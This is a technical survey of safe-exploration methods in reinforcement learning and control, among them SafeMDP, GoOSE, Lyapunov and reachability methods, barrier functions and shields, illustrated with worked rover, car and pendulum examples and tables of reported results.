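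SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for every option from a Gaussian process and certifies options that are close to ones with good scores. It then tries the option with the widest interval among the certified ones that might be the best or might, if measured, allow new options to be certified. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that always tries the certified option with the highest upper bound. On random functions over a grid of 50 by 50 points, this rule sometimes got stuck at a mediocre option because it never measured the low-scoring points at the edge of the certified region, and better points lay beyond them. On recorded film ratings and muscle responses of rats to spinal stimulation, both rules very rarely made an unsafe choice, while a standard algorithm with no safety constraint soon made one.

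### Adding movement

A rover can reach a certified square only by driving there, and it has to be able to leave afterwards. Turchetta and colleagues built these restrictions into SafeMDP, their version of SafeOpt for Markov decision processes. SafeMDP admits a state only if the rover can enter it in one move from a state already admitted and can return to the admitted states through safe states. The second condition serves the same purpose as Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy, but it is easier to check because the transitions are known.

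At the start of each round, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for every state $s$. The lower bound $l(s)$ and upper bound $u(s)$ are a chosen number of standard deviations below and above the Gaussian process's prediction. The algorithm then intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so the bounds can only tighten and a certified state never loses its certificate when new data arrives.

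The lower bounds determine the pessimistic safe set, which contains the only states that the rover may enter. A state $s$ passes the test if some state $s'$ already in the set satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert \;\ge\; h ,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. In words, even if the value at $s'$ is as low as its interval allows, and drops towards $s$ as fast as it can, it is still no lower than the threshold when it gets there. The algorithm then removes any state that the rover could not enter or could not leave again.

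The upper bounds show where a measurement could help. Replacing $l(s')$ with $u(s')$ gives the optimistic safe set, which contains the states that further measurements might still certify. Later algorithms track this whole set. SafeMDP uses the upper bounds only to find "expanders", states in the pessimistic set where measuring a value at the top of the interval would certify at least one new state.

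The rover takes the shortest path inside the pessimistic set to the expander with the widest interval, takes a measurement there and starts the next round. It stops when no expanders remain, or when it has estimated the value at each of them to within a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

### Five cells in a row

Suppose the rover stands in cell 1, at one end of a row of five cells, each one step from the next. The safety value is the firmness of the ground on a scale from 0 to 10. The rover sinks where firmness is below $h=2$, and firmness changes by at most $L=3$ per step. One reading gives a cell's value to within 1, and the average of four readings gives it to within 0.5. For a cell without readings, the interval of possible values is the whole scale. At the start, the rover knows only that cell 1 is safe.

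| Reading | Interval | Test for the next cell | Certified cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 1: 7 | 6 to 8 | Cell 2: 6 − 3 = 3, passes | 1, 2 |
| Cell 2: 6.5 | 5.5 to 7.5 | Cell 3: 5.5 − 3 = 2.5, passes | 1, 2, 3 |
| Cell 3: 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 | Cell 4: 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, fails | 1, 2, 3 |
| Cell 3, average of four: 5.5 | 5 to 6 | Cell 4: 5 − 3 = 2, passes | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Cell 4: 3 | 2 to 4 | Cell 5: 2 − 3 = −1, fails | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

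After the first reading, cells 1 and 2 are both expanders. Cell 1 is one because, if its firmness were really 8, that would be just enough to certify cell 3, two steps away. The rover goes to cell 2 because its interval is wider. At cell 3, one reading is not enough to certify cell 4. The top of the interval would be enough, since 6.5 − 3 = 3.5, so cell 3 is still an expander and the rover repeats the measurement until the lower bound rises to 5. At cell 4, even the top of the interval gives only 4 − 3 = 1 for cell 5, so no expander remains and the rover stops. Cell 5 may in fact be safe, with a firmness of 2.5, but the rover cannot establish this from the cells it can safely measure.

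Suppose there is a ledge between cells 2 and 3 that the rover can descend but not climb. Cell 3 still passes the firmness test, but the rover can't get back from it, so cell 3 and everything beyond it stay out of the pessimistic set.

### Why the rover stays safe

The proof is a short induction. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, write it out for a successor of SafeMDP. Suppose that every interval, for every state and in every round, contains the true safety value $g$. The seed is safe by assumption. If all states certified up to round $t-1$ are safe, and a new state $s$ passes the test in round $t$ because of $s'$, then

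$$g(s)\;\ge\; g(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\;\ge\; l_t(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\;\ge\; h .$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant, and it fails if the designer has set $L$ too low. The second holds because the interval at $s'$ contains the true value, and the third is the test. So $s$ is safe too. Because the rover moves only between certified states and each move ends in the predicted state, it never enters an unsafe one.

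The only uncertain step in this argument is the assumption that the intervals are all correct. If this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, the entire run is safe with at least that probability, however long it lasts.

Intervals that are correct everywhere and at all times have to be wide. In SafeMDP's theorem they extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ error bars to either side of the prediction, with

$$\beta_t = 2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta) .$$

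$B$ is an assumed cap on the complexity of the safety function, and $\gamma_t$ is the information gain, the most information that $t$ measurements can provide about that function. At the hundredth measurement with $\delta=0.05$, an information gain of only 1 would require about 363 error bars, even without the term for $B$. With intervals that wide, a rover would certify very little in a realistic number of measurements. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2, which gives 1.4 error bars. They say this aims at safety in each round, not over the whole run. They also certified states directly from the Gaussian process's lower bounds and used $L$ only to find expanders.

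The experiment simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, divided into 8,400 one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold ruled out slopes above 25 degrees. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach and attempted no unsafe moves. Turchetta and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it drove over the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. Without expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

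SafeMDP also comes with a proof that, after a finite number of measurements, the pessimistic set includes every state that any algorithm could certify from the same seed with accuracy $\varepsilon$. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the number of safely reachable states and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Reward, and fewer measurements

SafeMDP only maps the safe region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward that the agent also has to learn. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set as SafeMDP does. It then stays inside that set and looks for the best policy there, assuming each state has the highest reward that is still plausible. Wachi and Sui prove that, after the first stage, the policy is close to the best one that stays within the safely reachable states.

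Mapping the whole region first is wasteful if the reward lies near the start, so Wachi and Sui added a rule for stopping early. The agent plans in a hypothetical world made up of the optimistic safe set, where certified states give the lowest reward that is still plausible and all others give the highest. If the best policy in that world never leaves the certified states, further exploration can't lead to a better one, and the second stage begins. This rule keeps the proof of near-optimal reward. A variant also takes into account how likely each uncertified state is to turn out safe. It performs better in practice but lacks that proof, and neither rule affects safety.

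GoOSE avoids the same waste by choosing its measurements according to the task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents it as an add-on for any algorithm that proposes where to go next without regard for safety. If the proposed state is in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. If not, it measures at the expanders most relevant to the proposal until it has either certified the state or dropped it from the optimistic set, in which case it requests another proposal. A rover in the row of cells that only needed to reach cell 2 would need a single reading. GoOSE also repeats the certification test within a round, so one good reading can certify a whole chain of states, whereas SafeMDP moves its boundary by one step per round.

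On Mars maps with 100 to 150 squares per side, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to a given goal, and 38% as much computing time per round. On synthetic maps with 20 to 90 squares per side, it needed about 40% as many measurements. With SEO, an earlier reward-seeking algorithm, the rover travelled a much shorter distance on the Mars maps than with GoOSE, but SEO took five times as much computing time per round as SafeMDP and was not proven to find a path whenever one existed. The amount GoOSE saves depends on the task. Some tasks require the agent to learn about the entire region, so GoOSE's worst-case bound has the same form as SafeMDP's.

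### Unknown transitions

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and GoOSE all assume known transitions. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, by Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, drops this assumption. Its algorithm, ASE, handles finite problems where actions have random outcomes whose probabilities the agent doesn't know. The agent knows which actions do immediate harm, but it has to learn which of the others lead to states where harm is unavoidable.

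The paper opens with a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. To learn from such practice, ASE needs an analogy function, which the designer supplies. For any two state-action pairs, the function matches their possible outcomes and gives an upper limit on how much the probabilities can differ. One test problem is a platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces, where the same jump from two places on the same kind of surface counts as analogous. The agent can therefore use jumps in the middle of a platform to learn what would happen near its edge.

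When outcomes are random, unlike in SafeMDP, the agent must know every state an action might lead to, including the rare ones, before it can call the action safe. ASE therefore requires a known lower bound $\tau$ on the probability of every possible outcome. If $\tau=0.1$, the chance of missing a given outcome in 100 tries is at most about 1 in 38,000. Without such a bound, no number of tries would rule out an outcome the agent has not yet seen.

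Under these assumptions, ASE provably never takes a dangerous action, with high probability, in a run of any length. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is at most polynomial in quantities such as the numbers of states and actions. In the platform game and in a grid world of islands surrounded by danger, ASE reached no unsafe states. R-max, given the same analogies, reached an average of 542 in the game and 5,016 in the grid world. However, the proof requires analogies good enough that every step on the way back from a new state closely resembles something the agent can already do safely. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter left continuous states to future work.

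### A cheaper estimate: CoLSAFE-MDP

The Gaussian process itself also limits these methods, because the cost of updating it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In September 2026, Murali and colleagues presented CoLSAFE-MDP, which keeps the two stages of SNO-MDP and its pessimistic and optimistic sets but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average. This average, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, dates from 1964. Its estimate of the safety value at a state $s$ after $t$ readings $y_1,\dots,y_t$, taken at states $s_1,\dots,s_t$, is

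$$\hat g_t(s)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}K(s,s_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}K(s,s_i)} .$$

The weight $K$ is zero for readings taken farther away than a distance $\lambda$, called the bandwidth. In the tests, $K$ was 1 for all other readings, so the estimate was a plain average of the nearby readings.

The width of the confidence interval has two parts. The first is $L\lambda$, because a reading from a distance $\lambda$ away can differ from the true value at $s$ by that much, however much data is collected. The second comes from measurement noise and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of readings. The grid test of Murali and colleagues uses 400 states, $L=0.08$, $\lambda=1$, a noise level of 0.04 and $\delta=0.05$. With these values, the formula gives an error of at most 0.33 after one nearby reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and this bound can never fall below $L\lambda=0.08$.

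For each state, the algorithm stores running totals of the weighted readings, the weights and the squared weights. A new reading changes these totals only for states within the bandwidth, so the thousandth update takes no longer than the first. This works because the list of states is finite and the agent knows in advance every point where it will need an estimate. Only the estimate is updated in constant time, and the algorithm must still recompute its safe sets over the list of states.

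Murali and colleagues also bound the number of moves $t^*$ that the exploration stage can take:

$$t^*\le D\,|\mathcal S|\,N .$$

Let $\bar\beta$ be the error that the designer accepts, and let $N$ be the number of nearby readings needed to reduce the error at a state to $\bar\beta$. The agent always travels to the most uncertain candidate state and takes a reading there. After $N$ visits, a state's error is low enough that the agent won't choose it again during exploration, so the agent makes at most $|\mathcal S|\,N$ trips, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Each trip takes at most $D$ moves, where $D$ is the largest shortest-path distance between any two certified states. In the 400-state grid, an accepted error of 0.12 requires $N=24$. If no two cells are more than 38 moves apart, exploration ends within 364,800 moves. Real runs should be much shorter, because each reading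 also improves the estimates for neighbouring states.

The guarantee for reward is loose. The final policy's total discounted reward is within $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best safe policy's, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an accepted error $\bar\beta$ of 0.12, the gap can be as large as 24, out of a maximum possible total of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. More data can't reduce this bound below 16, because the accepted error must exceed $L\lambda=0.08$.

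For a more realistic test, Murali and colleagues used Martian terrain on a grid of 40 by 40 cells, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe and made up a sixth of the area. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP with early stopping. The reward stage took 35 seconds, compared with 76 for SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP never violated the safety constraint, while SNO-MDP violated it once. The violation doesn't contradict SNO-MDP's theorem, because the comparison used a fixed interval width instead of the one the theorem prescribes. Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, but this comparison is unreliable because their table lists 1,979 safe states on a grid of 1,600 cells.

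CoLSAFE-MDP saves computation but needs more measurements, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge. This suits a rover with a weak processor, but not one that must drive a long way for each measurement. The method no longer assumes a cap on the complexity of the safety function, but it still needs a known Lipschitz constant, a finite set of states and complete knowledge of where each action leads. Its tests, like SafeMDP's, used positions on a map, and Murali and colleagues name higher-dimensional problems as future work.

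### When the robot slips

In February 2026, Shinde and colleagues extended GoOSE with Safe Stochastic Explorer to handle random movement, such as a rover slipping on sand. They assume that the agent knows the probabilities of slipping. A safe way back is hard to define because no path is certain. Their algorithm keeps a state only if some action has a chance of bringing the robot closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the states still under consideration. Removing one state can make others unsafe, so the algorithm repeats the check on the remaining states. From any state that passes every check, the robot may need many attempts to return to the safe set, but it eventually does so with probability 1.

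The first test used a simulated robot on a square map with unsafe regions such as craters. The robot moved to the intended grid point with probability 0.35 and otherwise slid to one of the two points diagonally next to it. In 80 runs, Safe Stochastic Explorer always reached its goal and never entered an unsafe state. A version of GoOSE that could replan but ignored the randomness entered an unsafe state in 65% of its runs.

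*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) notes that most methods based on Gaussian processes divide the domain into a finite set of points, so they do not carry over directly to continuous domains. Shinde and colleagues give up part of their guarantee to work in continuous spaces. Instead of keeping a list of safe states, they use the Gaussian process to estimate the safety value across the range of places where the robot might end up, and allow a move if the cautious end of that estimate is acceptable. They also no longer guarantee that the robot can return, so it can get stuck. Over 425 runs, the robot violated the safety constraint in 6.8%, compared with 49.8% for the version of GoOSE used as a comparison, and reached its goal in 70%. When the algorithm was made less cautious whenever it ran out of targets, the robot reached its goal in 88% of runs and violated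 the constraint in 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process.

The state in these tests was still a position on a plane. Shinde and colleagues also had a robot arm push through a group of containers without tipping any of them too far, where safety depends on the positions of the arm and every container. They fitted a separate Gaussian process for each container, using only the arm's position relative to it, rather than one over all the positions together. This keeps each model small but leaves out the effects of collisions between containers. In 55 simulated runs, the arm tipped a container too far in at most 3.6%, compared with 51% for a version that did not account for randomness.

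## Certifying regions of a continuous state space

A rover that stops on a firm square of ground stays there, so an algorithm can certify squares one at a time. A helicopter or a pendulum keeps moving, so the safety of its present state depends on the states it will pass through next. Control theorists therefore certify a whole region at once. The region must be "forward invariant", meaning that a system that starts inside it and follows a suitable policy never leaves. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, such a region contains infinitely many states, and no algorithm can check them one by one.

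### Lyapunov functions

A marble released in a bowl rolls back and forth, never climbs higher than its starting point, and comes to rest at the bottom. A Lyapunov function $v$ generalises the marble's height to other systems. It is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. Suppose that, under a policy $\pi$ and dynamics $f$, each step lowers it,

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x),$$

for every state $x$ with $v(x)\le c$ except the goal itself. A system that starts in this set then stays in it and converges to the goal. Control engineers call such a set a region of attraction. For mechanical systems, energy is often a good choice of $v$.

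Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, based a safe exploration method on this condition. The designer supplies a rough model of the dynamics, a Lyapunov function, Lipschitz constants and an initial policy that works close to the goal. A Gaussian process then learns how the true dynamics differ from the rough model.

The algorithm checks the condition only on a grid of states, so it demands a somewhat larger decrease there to cover the states in between:

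$$u_n(x) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau .$$

Here $u_n(x)$ is the highest plausible value of $v$ after the next step, $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and $L_{\Delta v}$ combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and $v$. With $L_{\Delta v}=3$ and $\tau=0.01$, the margin is 0.03. A grid point where $v$ is 0.40 therefore passes only if $u_n$ is below 0.37. If the model predicts 0.34 but could be wrong by 0.05, the point fails. It passes after more data reduces the possible error to 0.02. Close to the goal, where $v$ is below 0.03, no point can pass, so the designer has to specify in advance that a small region there is safe.

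The certified region is the largest set $v(x)\le c$ in which every grid point passes. Inside it, the agent considers only actions whose plausible outcomes all stay in the region, and tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. This action does not have to lower $v$, because the certified policy can take over afterwards. Each new measurement narrows the error bars, which lets the algorithm improve the policy and enlarge the region.

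Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright. Its motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle, and the rough model assumed too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a small neural network. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen. As with SafeMDP, the theorem's error bars were too wide for efficient learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used two standard deviations instead. This gives a high probability of safety for each state separately, but not jointly for all states throughout training.

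The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the pendulum has only two. For larger systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where the check needs it. The choice of $v$ also limits the certified region, which always has the shape of one of $v$'s level sets. A badly chosen $v$ can therefore leave out many states from which the policy would have recovered.

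### Working backwards from failure

A helicopter can be safe without heading for a fixed goal. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability drops the goal and computes which states can still avoid failure. Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with failure at zero or below. The calculation starts at the last step $K$ and works backwards:

$$V(x,K)=\ell(x),\qquad V(x,k)=\min\Big(\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d),\,k+1\big)\Big).$$

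The value $V$ is the smallest margin along the path when the controller always picks the best action $u$ and a disturbance $d$, such as wind, is always the worst possible. In continuous time, $V$ satisfies a partial differential equation.

Suppose a car is 7 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step. After each step, the driver can change the speed by at most 1 metre per step. The driver's best option is to brake, so the car moves 3 metres, then 2, then 1, and stops 1 metre from the wall. The value of the starting state is 7 with no steps left to run, 4 with one, 2 with two, and 1 with three or more, so the state is safe. If the car starts 6 metres away, the value falls to zero and the car hits the wall. The car is undamaged at the start but already in what Hans and colleagues call a supercritical state.

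Once the designer has $V$, the learner may take any action while $V$ is well above zero. A safety controller has to intervene only at the boundary, where it takes the action that maximises $V$. If the model and the disturbance limits are correct, and apart from numerical error, this guarantee holds for every permitted disturbance, not just with high probability. Researchers can use the method for exploration by treating uncertainty about the dynamics as part of the disturbance. Yang and colleagues describe earlier methods that do this with Gaussian models and relax the constraint as data comes in.

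Standard solvers store $V$ on a grid. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put the practical limit for these solvers at about five state variables. Others had reached seven with a very coarse grid, but numerical errors built up quickly. The choice of coordinates can determine whether a problem is within this limit. A collision problem between two aircraft has three variables in relative coordinates, and a grid of about a million points is enough. Listing the position and heading of each aircraft separately gives six variables, which Bansal and Tomlin consider intractable for such a solver.

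### How far the safe region can grow

These calculations certify a region for the present model, and new data can enlarge that region. Yang and colleagues determined the limit of this growth. Their uncertain model gives every next state that is still possible after each state and action. A "feasible zone" is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraints and every possible next state also has an action in the zone. An agent that takes only actions in the zone can therefore continue forever without violating the constraints.

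To find the largest such zone, their algorithm, SEE, computes a number $G$ for each pair. If $x$ violates a constraint, $G(x,u)=1$. Otherwise

$$G(x,u)=\gamma\,\max_{x'}\,\min_{u'}\,G(x',u'),$$

where $x'$ ranges over the possible next states and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. If the worst case leads to a violation after three steps, $G=\gamma^3$. If the agent can always avoid a violation, $G=0$ and the pair belongs to the zone.

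The agent then explores the zone and records the true outcome of every pair in it. Outside the zone, SEE uses the Lipschitz constant to rule out next states. For example, if one pair leads to position 4 and the constant is 1.73, any pair at distance 1 from it must lead to a position within 1.73 of 4. A smaller set of possible outcomes may allow a larger zone, so SEE repeats both steps until neither the zone nor the model changes. Yang and colleagues call this point the equilibrium of safe exploration. They also prove that some assumption of continuity, which most earlier methods took for granted, is necessary, because a zone that is already the largest for its model can grow only if data from inside it rules out possibilities outside it.

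Finding every outcome that can be ruled out is NP-hard. SEE uses a faster test that may fail to rule out some impossible outcomes, which makes the agent more cautious but not less safe. In three simulated tasks, it never violated a constraint.

| Task | State variables | State-action pairs | Share of the true largest zone found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point mass on a line | 2 | 6,355 | 100% |
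| Pendulum | 2 | 3,087 | 52% |
| Vehicle steering past an obstacle | 3 | 35,805 | 96% |

The results depend heavily on prior knowledge. For the point mass, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, SEE still found the whole zone, but with 2.00 it found only 1% of it, because exploration stopped after two rounds. The agent can also start an episode in any state it chooses, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a helicopter.

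Let $N$ be the number of state-action pairs and $M$ the largest number of outcomes in the model for any one pair. The worst-case running time of the faster test grows as $N^3M^3$, and going from the point mass to the vehicle multiplies $N^3$ by about 180. Yang and colleagues propose using neural networks for larger systems but did not test them.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $B$ needs no grid while the system is running. It is positive inside the certified region and zero on its boundary, and at every moment the controller may take any action $u$ that satisfies

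$$\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,B(x),$$

where $f$ now gives the rate of change of the state and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $B$ changes. Deep inside the region $B$ may fall quickly, near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

For a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a suitable $B$ is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop. Under the inequality with $\alpha=1$ per second, the car can keep that speed if the obstacle is 20 metres away. If it is still travelling at that speed 14 metres from the obstacle, it must brake at 3 metres per second squared or harder, and at 10 metres it must brake fully.

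For many machines the inequality is linear in the action. A quadratic program, a small optimisation solved at each step, can then find the permitted action closest to the one the learner proposed. Yang and colleagues cite such a filter around a model-free learner, as well as uses in adaptive cruise control and two-legged walking.

$B$ is hard to find because every state in the region must have an action that satisfies the inequality. Bansal and Tomlin note that this is difficult when controls are limited or disturbances are present. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so a car that follows the rule above and waits until 10 metres to brake will crash. Designers can use a larger margin, but according to Yang and colleagues, constraints written by hand are usually so strict that they leave the learner an unreasonably small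 region.

Researchers also train neural networks as barrier functions, and must then verify the inequality over the whole region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) both propose ways to make this check practical for larger systems.

### Predictive control with a backup plan

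Predictive control needs only a small region certified in advance and a backup controller that can keep the system inside it. At each step, the algorithm plans a short sequence of actions that must satisfy the constraints and end in this region for any dynamics within the model's error bars. Suppose it finds a plan of ten actions. The system carries out the first, and the algorithm plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, the system carries out the other nine actions and then switches to the backup controller, so a system that starts with a safe plan always has one.

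Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) applied this scheme to exploration in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. They model the dynamics with a Gaussian process and enclose all plausible future states in a chain of ellipsoids, which keeps the system safe with high probability. Their test was again a simulated pendulum with two state variables.

The scheme needs no grid, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the uncertainty grows along the plan. If each prediction can be off by 0.01 and each step can multiply earlier errors by 1.5, the error after ten steps can reach 1.13. Long plans may then fail the constraints even when the real system would have been safe, while short plans keep the robot near where it started.

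In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues consider an agent that knows the dynamics but has to learn where the constraints lie. They prove that it stays safe and finishes exploring after a finite number of measurements, and they demonstrate the method on a simulated car. Their *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) covers unknown dynamics. The planner predicts outcomes with a finite number of dynamics functions drawn from a Gaussian process, rather than with one large enclosure around all possible outcomes. This makes it less cautious while keeping a high-probability guarantee.

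### Shields and camera images

If the designer can describe the safety problem with a finite number of cases, the backward calculation is simple. The algorithm deletes the unsafe cases, then repeatedly deletes any case in which every available action might lead to a deleted one, until there are no more to delete. During learning, a "shield" blocks any action that might lead to a deleted case. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) brought this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

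The finite description, called an abstraction, has to include everything the real system might do. For the car in front of the wall, the designer could round the distance down and the speed up to whole numbers. A car 6.8 metres away at a speed of 2.6 then counts as 6 metres away at a speed of 3. That case is deleted, although the real car could stop within 4.8 metres. A finer abstraction would avoid deleting this safe state but would need more cases.

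The learner does not have to use the abstraction. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020), a neural network chooses actions from camera images, while a separate safety check uses only the positions of a few objects. The system, VSRL, uses an object detector to find these positions in each image. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector before reinforcement learning began, on artificial scenes made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background.

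The safety check is a formula that a theorem prover has verified in advance. In the simplest case, a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle at speed $v$, can brake at a rate $B$ and chooses a new acceleration $a$ every $T$ seconds. It may choose $a$ only if

$$2B\,(\text{gap}-\varepsilon)\;>\;v^2+(a+B)(aT^2+2Tv),$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for the detector's error. The inequality holds if the vehicle could accelerate at $a$ for the full $T$ seconds and still brake in time. At 10 metres per second, with brakes of 5 metres per second squared and a decision every half second, it may keep its speed only if the gap exceeds 15 metres plus $\varepsilon$. If the learner proposes a forbidden action, VSRL replaces it with a random permitted one.

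Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO, the standard learning algorithm on which they had built it.

| Simulated task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect some objects, avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
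| Clean up without hitting obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the first task, the detector did not report the objects the agent had to collect, because they did not affect safety. The policy learned to find them from the image.

An image contains thousands of numbers, but VSRL's certificate covers only a few positions and speeds. A method described as safe "with high-dimensional inputs" may therefore have a certificate that covers a much smaller space than the policy observes. Certifying only those quantities is sensible when they determine whether an action is safe. It works less well for a robot hand holding a soft object, where safety may depend on many contact points at once.

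The proof also assumes that the detector's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, that a safe action is always available, and that the models of the environment and of the agent's behaviour include everything that can really happen. The first assumption makes the guarantee depend on the images again, because the detector must meet its error limit on every possible image, and nobody proved that it does. Hunt and colleagues name robustness to adversarial images as a next step.

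### Neural networks in place of grids

Where safety depends on many state variables, a neural network can replace the grid. Bansal and Tomlin train a network that takes a state and a time and returns the value $V$. They pick random states and times, measure how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and adjust the network to reduce that error, so they need no precomputed solution to train on. They also require the output at the final time to match the known safety margin. The equation involves the slopes of $V$, which ordinary networks represent poorly, so Bansal and Tomlin built theirs from sine functions.

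DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the state volume for two aircraft in relative coordinates. Training took 16 hours with three state variables, 17 with six, 20 with nine and 25 with ten. In the nine-variable problem, two aircraft try to escape a third. Earlier methods solved it one pair at a time and missed the states from which the pursuer can force the other two to collide with each other.

Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network's approximation errors make a theoretical guarantee difficult. Even if the average error during training is small, the error may be large in some part of the state space, and a learner seeking reward may well go there. The network's output therefore needs a separate check.

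Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, check it formally. A solver searches the whole continuous domain for a state and time at which the network violates the equation by more than $\varepsilon_2$, or the final condition by more than $\varepsilon_1$. If it finds one, the network trains on more points nearby and the search begins again. If the solver proves that none exists, the true value differs from the network's by at most

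$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\,(T-t),$$

where $T-t$ is the remaining time. With $\varepsilon_1=0.01$, $\varepsilon_2=0.02$ and one second to go, the designer can trust every state whose computed value is above 0.03. With ten seconds to go, the threshold rises to 0.21. Solanki and colleagues describe the search as computationally intensive, and the example that they work through has two state variables, so this check restores the proof on a system that a grid could also have handled.

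A statistical check scales much better. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) proposed certifying a learned region from random samples. If more than 1% of a region were unsafe, the chance that 2,300 random starting states would all turn out safe is less than 1 in 10 billion. This calculation is the same for two state variables or eighty. But the certificate allows up to 1% of the region to be unsafe, and an exploring agent, which does not pick its states at random, could spend much of its time in that 1%.

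In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (September 2026), Feng, Sahin and colleagues used this check on some of the largest problems so far. Their method does not use the slopes of $V$. To choose an action, it sets each control to its upper and then its lower limit and compares the values of the resulting states. It trains backwards from the final time in short windows, freezing each finished window before moving to the preceding one.

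| Problem | Dimension | How Feng and colleagues checked the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two cars in a narrow passage | 10 state variables | Random samples: 3.8% of all states certified |
| Quadrotor flying through a gate | 13 state variables | Random samples: 3.7% of all states certified |
| Publisher-subscriber network | 40 state variables | Exact solution: 2.3% of failing states marked safe |
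| Publisher-subscriber network | 80 state variables | Exact solution: 2.1% of failing states marked safe |
| Race car steered from an image | Over 16,000 inputs | Trial runs: no collisions |

The certified shares are small mainly because most random states cannot be kept safe, such as those where a car is already speeding towards an obstacle. For realistic starting states in the two-car problem, the check certified the entire region. It could not certify any part of the regions learned by two earlier methods. One of these was the successor to DeepReach from Feng, Qiu and Bansal's *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025).

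The largest problem among these methods has 80 state variables, but it is easier than its size suggests. The network has one uncontrolled "publisher" and 79 "subscribers", and its dynamics can be split into smaller parts, so an exact solution is available for comparison. Bansal and Tomlin had already suspected that neural solvers succeed because many value functions have a simpler structure than their dimension implies, and they do not expect such solvers to escape the exponential growth in general. The 13-variable quadrotor is therefore the hardest problem with a statistical certificate.

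Two papers from November 2026 try to make the errors less dangerous. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network so that it tends to overestimate the unsafe region, which means marking some safe states as unsafe. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, combine two estimates of each state's value and keep the lower one. They tested their method on a 13-variable quadrotor and a 40-variable publisher-subscriber network, and found that measuring errors by volume can miss mistakes at the boundary of the safe region, where a safety controller has to intervene.

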